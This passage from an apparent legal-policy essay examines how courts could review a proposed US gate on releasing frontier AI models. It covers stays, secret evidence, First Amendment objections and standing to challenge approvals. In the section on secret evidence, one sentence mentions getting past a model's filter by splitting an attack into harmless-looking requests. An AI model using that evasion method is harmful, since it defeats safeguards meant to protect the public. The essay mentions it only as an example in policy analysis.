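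The September ruling shows that a deferential court may demand little of the government. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to Krumins. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The case concerned what the military buys, and a court might look harder at an order that stops a company from selling to anyone.

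*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) is a closer precedent for a release gate. Makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids needed the FDA's approval when it was unclear what evidence the agency would require. They complained that the FDA had first suggested long-term studies might be unnecessary, then rejected their applications for lacking such studies. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the FDA had not changed its position unfairly. It did not decide what should follow from the FDA's failure to read the companies' marketing plans, which the agency had earlier called critical.

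An AI developer can't rely on a court to intervene if the tests change during a review. The statute should therefore require the authority to judge each model by the test protocols in force when the developer submitted it, unless a newly discovered danger makes those protocols inadequate.

A developer that wins its appeal may still be unable to release its model, because a court that finds a mistake normally sends the case back to the agency, which can refuse again for better reasons. Congress should give the agency a short deadline for the new decision, perhaps 14 days. Otherwise, a careless refusal could keep a model off the market longer than a careful one.

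### Stays

A stay suspends an agency's decision while a court reviews it. Judges weigh the challenger's chance of winning, the irreparable harm it would suffer without a stay, the harm to others, and the public interest. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The judges accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer "some degree of irreparable harm" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*), but they were reluctant to manage how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict" (quoted in MeriTalk).

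Another defect of an ordinary stay is that it does not help a developer that was refused permission to release a model. If a court suspends an order that took a model offline, the model can come back, but suspending a refusal leaves the legal prohibition on release in place. The statute should therefore let the court order a limited release, such as hosted access for customers whose identity the developer has checked. It should not let the court allow publication of the weights before the final judgment, because a later ruling for the government could not undo it.

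Refusals need not be as hard to suspend as emergency orders would be under the FRONTIER Act. A lawsuit would not automatically suspend a final order, which is reasonable if the danger is real. But no court could review or suspend a provisional order until the Secretary replaced it with a final one. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse after 45 days, a court might never review it. The June restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so Lutnick could have imposed much the same restrictions under this bill, with better documentation but without court review.

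The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, is unconstitutional. A developer that accepted that the power is constitutional but said the Secretary had used it to punish criticism might not qualify for the exception. Congress should open the exception to any constitutional claim and let a judge decide within days whether a provisional order has a plausible basis.

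### Agency order or court order first

Under the Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar, as reported, the agency could block a release, and the company would have to go to court to challenge that decision. The senators had published no text when Stan described the draft in September, so the standard of review and the position on stays were unknown. They were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). By late October they had not moved the proposal forward, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

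Anthropic's draft bill would require Commerce officials to get a judge's order before shutting down a model, even after finding an imminent risk, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. The company has since recommended the same approach to California. Its October letter to Governor Newsom proposed court orders against models that pose a "serious risk", which sounds easier to prove than the imminent, billion-dollar danger in its federal draft.

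The order of events determines whether the developer or the public bears the burden of delay. Under the Senate draft, the model presumably stays off the market during the lawsuit, so a 60-day case would cost the developer in the example $330 million, even if the refusal was wrong. Under Anthropic's draft, the model is available until the judge acts, so the public bears the risk during those 60 days. The developer could also publish the weights in that time, and the judgment would come too late to prevent their release.

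Courts can move faster than this in an emergency. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period. But government lawyers need evidence before they can request an order, and under a law without a waiting period they might first learn of a model on the day it launches.

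Whoever has to start the lawsuit is also at a disadvantage. An agency with few lawyers will take only its clearest cases to court. A developer may hesitate to sue an agency that will review its next model, and a small developer may not be able to afford a lawsuit. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) mentions a lawsuit over the June export controls that was filed by a customer, Legion LegalTech, not Anthropic.

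Under merger law, companies must wait before closing a deal, but once the waiting period ends, an agency that still wants to stop the deal has to ask a judge for an injunction. Anthropic's June framework includes a similar option, in which an agency facing an imminent catastrophic risk could impose a provisional remedy that would end after a set period unless a court upheld it.

A release gate could work the same way. The authority could refuse a model on its own, but the refusal would expire after, say, 45 days unless the government had asked a court to extend it. A refusal the government was unwilling to defend would delay the developer by a few weeks at most. The government would have to prepare more cases, but only for the few models it refused. A developer that preferred to fix the model could agree to a longer hold and avoid court.

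### Ralls and secret evidence

A developer can't answer evidence it has never seen. The leading case on this problem in national-security reviews is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). Ralls, an American company owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four wind-farm projects in Oregon in 2012, near restricted Navy airspace. The foreign-investment committee (CFIUS) objected after the purchase, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. Neither the committee nor the president had shown Ralls the evidence against it.

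Although the law barred courts from reviewing the President's decision, the D.C. Circuit held that it could still decide whether Ralls had received a fair process. The court held that the Constitution entitled the company to learn of the intended action, see the unclassified evidence behind it, and have a chance to rebut that evidence. Ralls still settled with the government in 2015 and sold the wind farms.

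*Ralls* may protect a developer less before a release than after one. The company won because it already owned the projects when the government acted. A permit applicant generally has a constitutional right to a fair process only if the law entitles everyone who meets its conditions to a permit. An AI developer owns its model, but a court might decide that the developer doesn't yet have a property right to release it. Congress can remove the doubt by giving every applicant the rights that Ralls won.

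Those rights do not cover classified evidence, which could include most of the NSA's case against a model. The FRONTIER Act would give the developer "all information on which the Secretary relied" at the hearing, with no stated exception for secrets. Taken literally, this generous rule might force the Secretary to choose between exposing an intelligence source and dropping a justified order.

A summary of the secret evidence would usually be enough. For example, the developer needs to know that the tester got past its filter by splitting one attack into harmless-looking requests, but not which foreign group is trying this. The judge could read the full file and check that the summary is fair. If no useful summary is possible, Congress could adopt the British practice of appointing a special advocate, a lawyer with a security clearance who sees the secret evidence and argues for the excluded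 party. Special advocates generally cannot discuss that evidence with the people they represent, so they work best when the developer has already received the gist.

### Whether a release is protected speech

Developers could have a stronger objection under the First Amendment than any procedural one. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government classed such programs as munitions and required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three appeal judges held that the source code was protected expression, because programmers use code to explain ideas to each other. They struck down the licensing rules as a prior restraint, a restriction that stops speech before it happens.

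*Bernstein* is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests. The full appeals court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a rehearing took place. The judges had also stressed that they were not calling all software expressive. People can read source code to learn what its author meant, but nobody reads a model's 200 billion weights for that purpose. Rozenshtein argued on similar grounds in 2024 that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute model weights.

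A developer could argue that a ban on a model restricts what its users can read and write. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made this argument in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), relying mainly on users' own rights to speak and to receive information. Others think a model's output has no speaker to protect. In *Speech Certainty* (2025), Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy argued that people speak, in the constitutional sense, only when they know what they are saying, and that developers do not know what their models will produce.

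Courts have barely begun to choose between these views. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's suicide. The judge said she was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The case settled before an appeals court could rule. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports an August 2026 judgment that the government had punished Anthropic for protected speech. That judgment concerned the company's own statements, so it does not settle whether Claude's answers are protected speech.

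Supporters of a gate reply that it regulates a model for what it does. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld a ban on distributing it, because the ban was aimed at the unlocking. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to laws of this kind, which means the government must have an important aim and must not restrict substantially more speech than it needs to. The Supreme Court applied that test in January 2025 when it upheld the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban, and gave considerable weight to the government's judgement about national security.

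This reply is most convincing for hacking, because a model that breaks into a network is acting, and the damage is the same whatever it writes along the way. It is weaker for biology, where the danger usually lies in the information the model gives. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a more demanding test to a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice, because the ban depended on what people said, but still upheld it. A testing requirement limited to serious help with weapons could therefore survive even as a restriction on speech. A requirement that graded chatbots on their political answers, as China's tests do, would almost certainly be struck down.

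### The safeguards from Freedman v. Maryland

If judges treat a release gate as a licence to speak, it will have to satisfy *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman showed one without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it agreed that the board would have approved the film. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that a censor must bear the burden of proving that the expression is unprotected. The censor must also either grant the licence or go to court within a short fixed period, and the court must decide promptly.

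Anthropic's draft passes easily, because a release can't be blocked until a judge agrees. A refusal that expires unless the government goes to court should pass too. The Senate draft might fail, because the company would have to bring the case. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders might also fail, because no court can review them for up to 45 days.

Congress may not need all these safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court did not require them for park permits because the city's rules did not depend on what people planned to say. A court that saw a gate as a rule about capabilities could reason the same way. But including the safeguards would be a small burden compared with having a court strike down the whole gate after two years of litigation.

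Even if the developer of a high-scoring model bore the burden of proof during the review, the government would have to bear it in court under *Freedman*. The government could use the developer's failure to produce convincing tests as part of its evidence, so the earlier burden would still have some effect.

Courts could also strike down the reporting duties that accompany a pre-deployment gate on free-speech grounds, since an order to publish a risk report compels a company to speak. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post on the FRONTIER Act, notes that the bill has no clause linking its override of state laws to its federal duties, so the override would survive such a ruling. The post estimates that adding one sentence would fix this.

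### Challenging an approval

A developer can nearly always challenge a refusal, because the refusal costs it money. People who think the authority has approved a dangerous model will find it much harder to bring a case. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's looser rules for the drug mifepristone. The doctors did not prescribe or take the drug, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing, without considering whether the FDA had been right.

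A hospital that feared a cyberattack by someone using a newly approved model would face the same difficulty, because the attack might never happen and a stranger would have to carry it out. Courts have occasionally accepted a small but measurable risk as an injury. In 2006 the D.C. Circuit let an environmental group challenge a rule that added about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of skin cancer, because the group had nearly half a million members. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for a frontier model. A competing developer might show an injury more easily by pointing to lost sales, but it would represent the public poorly.

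The wording of the statute also affects who can challenge a decision in court. In June 2025, in *NRC v. Texas*, the Supreme Court threw out challenges by Texas and a local landowner to a licence for storing nuclear waste, because the law let only a "party" to the licensing proceeding sue and neither was one. Two days later, in *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor*, the Court let shops challenge the refusal of an e-cigarette they wanted to sell, because tobacco law allows a suit by "any person adversely affected". In an AI testing law, Congress could let any adversely affected person challenge approvals as well as refusals. It would also have to name a single court to stop companies from choosing one they prefer, as the e-cigarette manufacturer did by suing jointly with shops in another region.

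If only refusals can lead to a lawsuit, a cautious official has a reason to approve doubtful models. The official also has a reason to refuse them, since Congress and the press will demand answers if an approved model later causes a disaster. But that scrutiny comes only after the harm, while a developer can contest a refusal within a week.

Congress cannot abolish the standing rule, which comes from the Constitution, but the rule binds only courts. The board that reconsiders refusals could therefore also hear challenges to approvals from people who cannot show an injury. To keep frivolous challengers and competitors from delaying every launch, the statute could limit this right to the tester, state attorneys general, and a public advocate with a security clearance and a small staff. They would have ten days to object. A hosted model could stay available in the meantime, but the developer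 could not publish the weights until the ten days had passed and the board had ruled on any objection.

A right to information would also help outsiders. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court allowed voters to sue because an agency's decision had denied them information that the law required a political group to disclose. If an AI statute gave the public a right to the test summary, a researcher who could not get it would probably have standing to sue for it. The court could order the authority to publish the summary but could not withdraw the model in that case.
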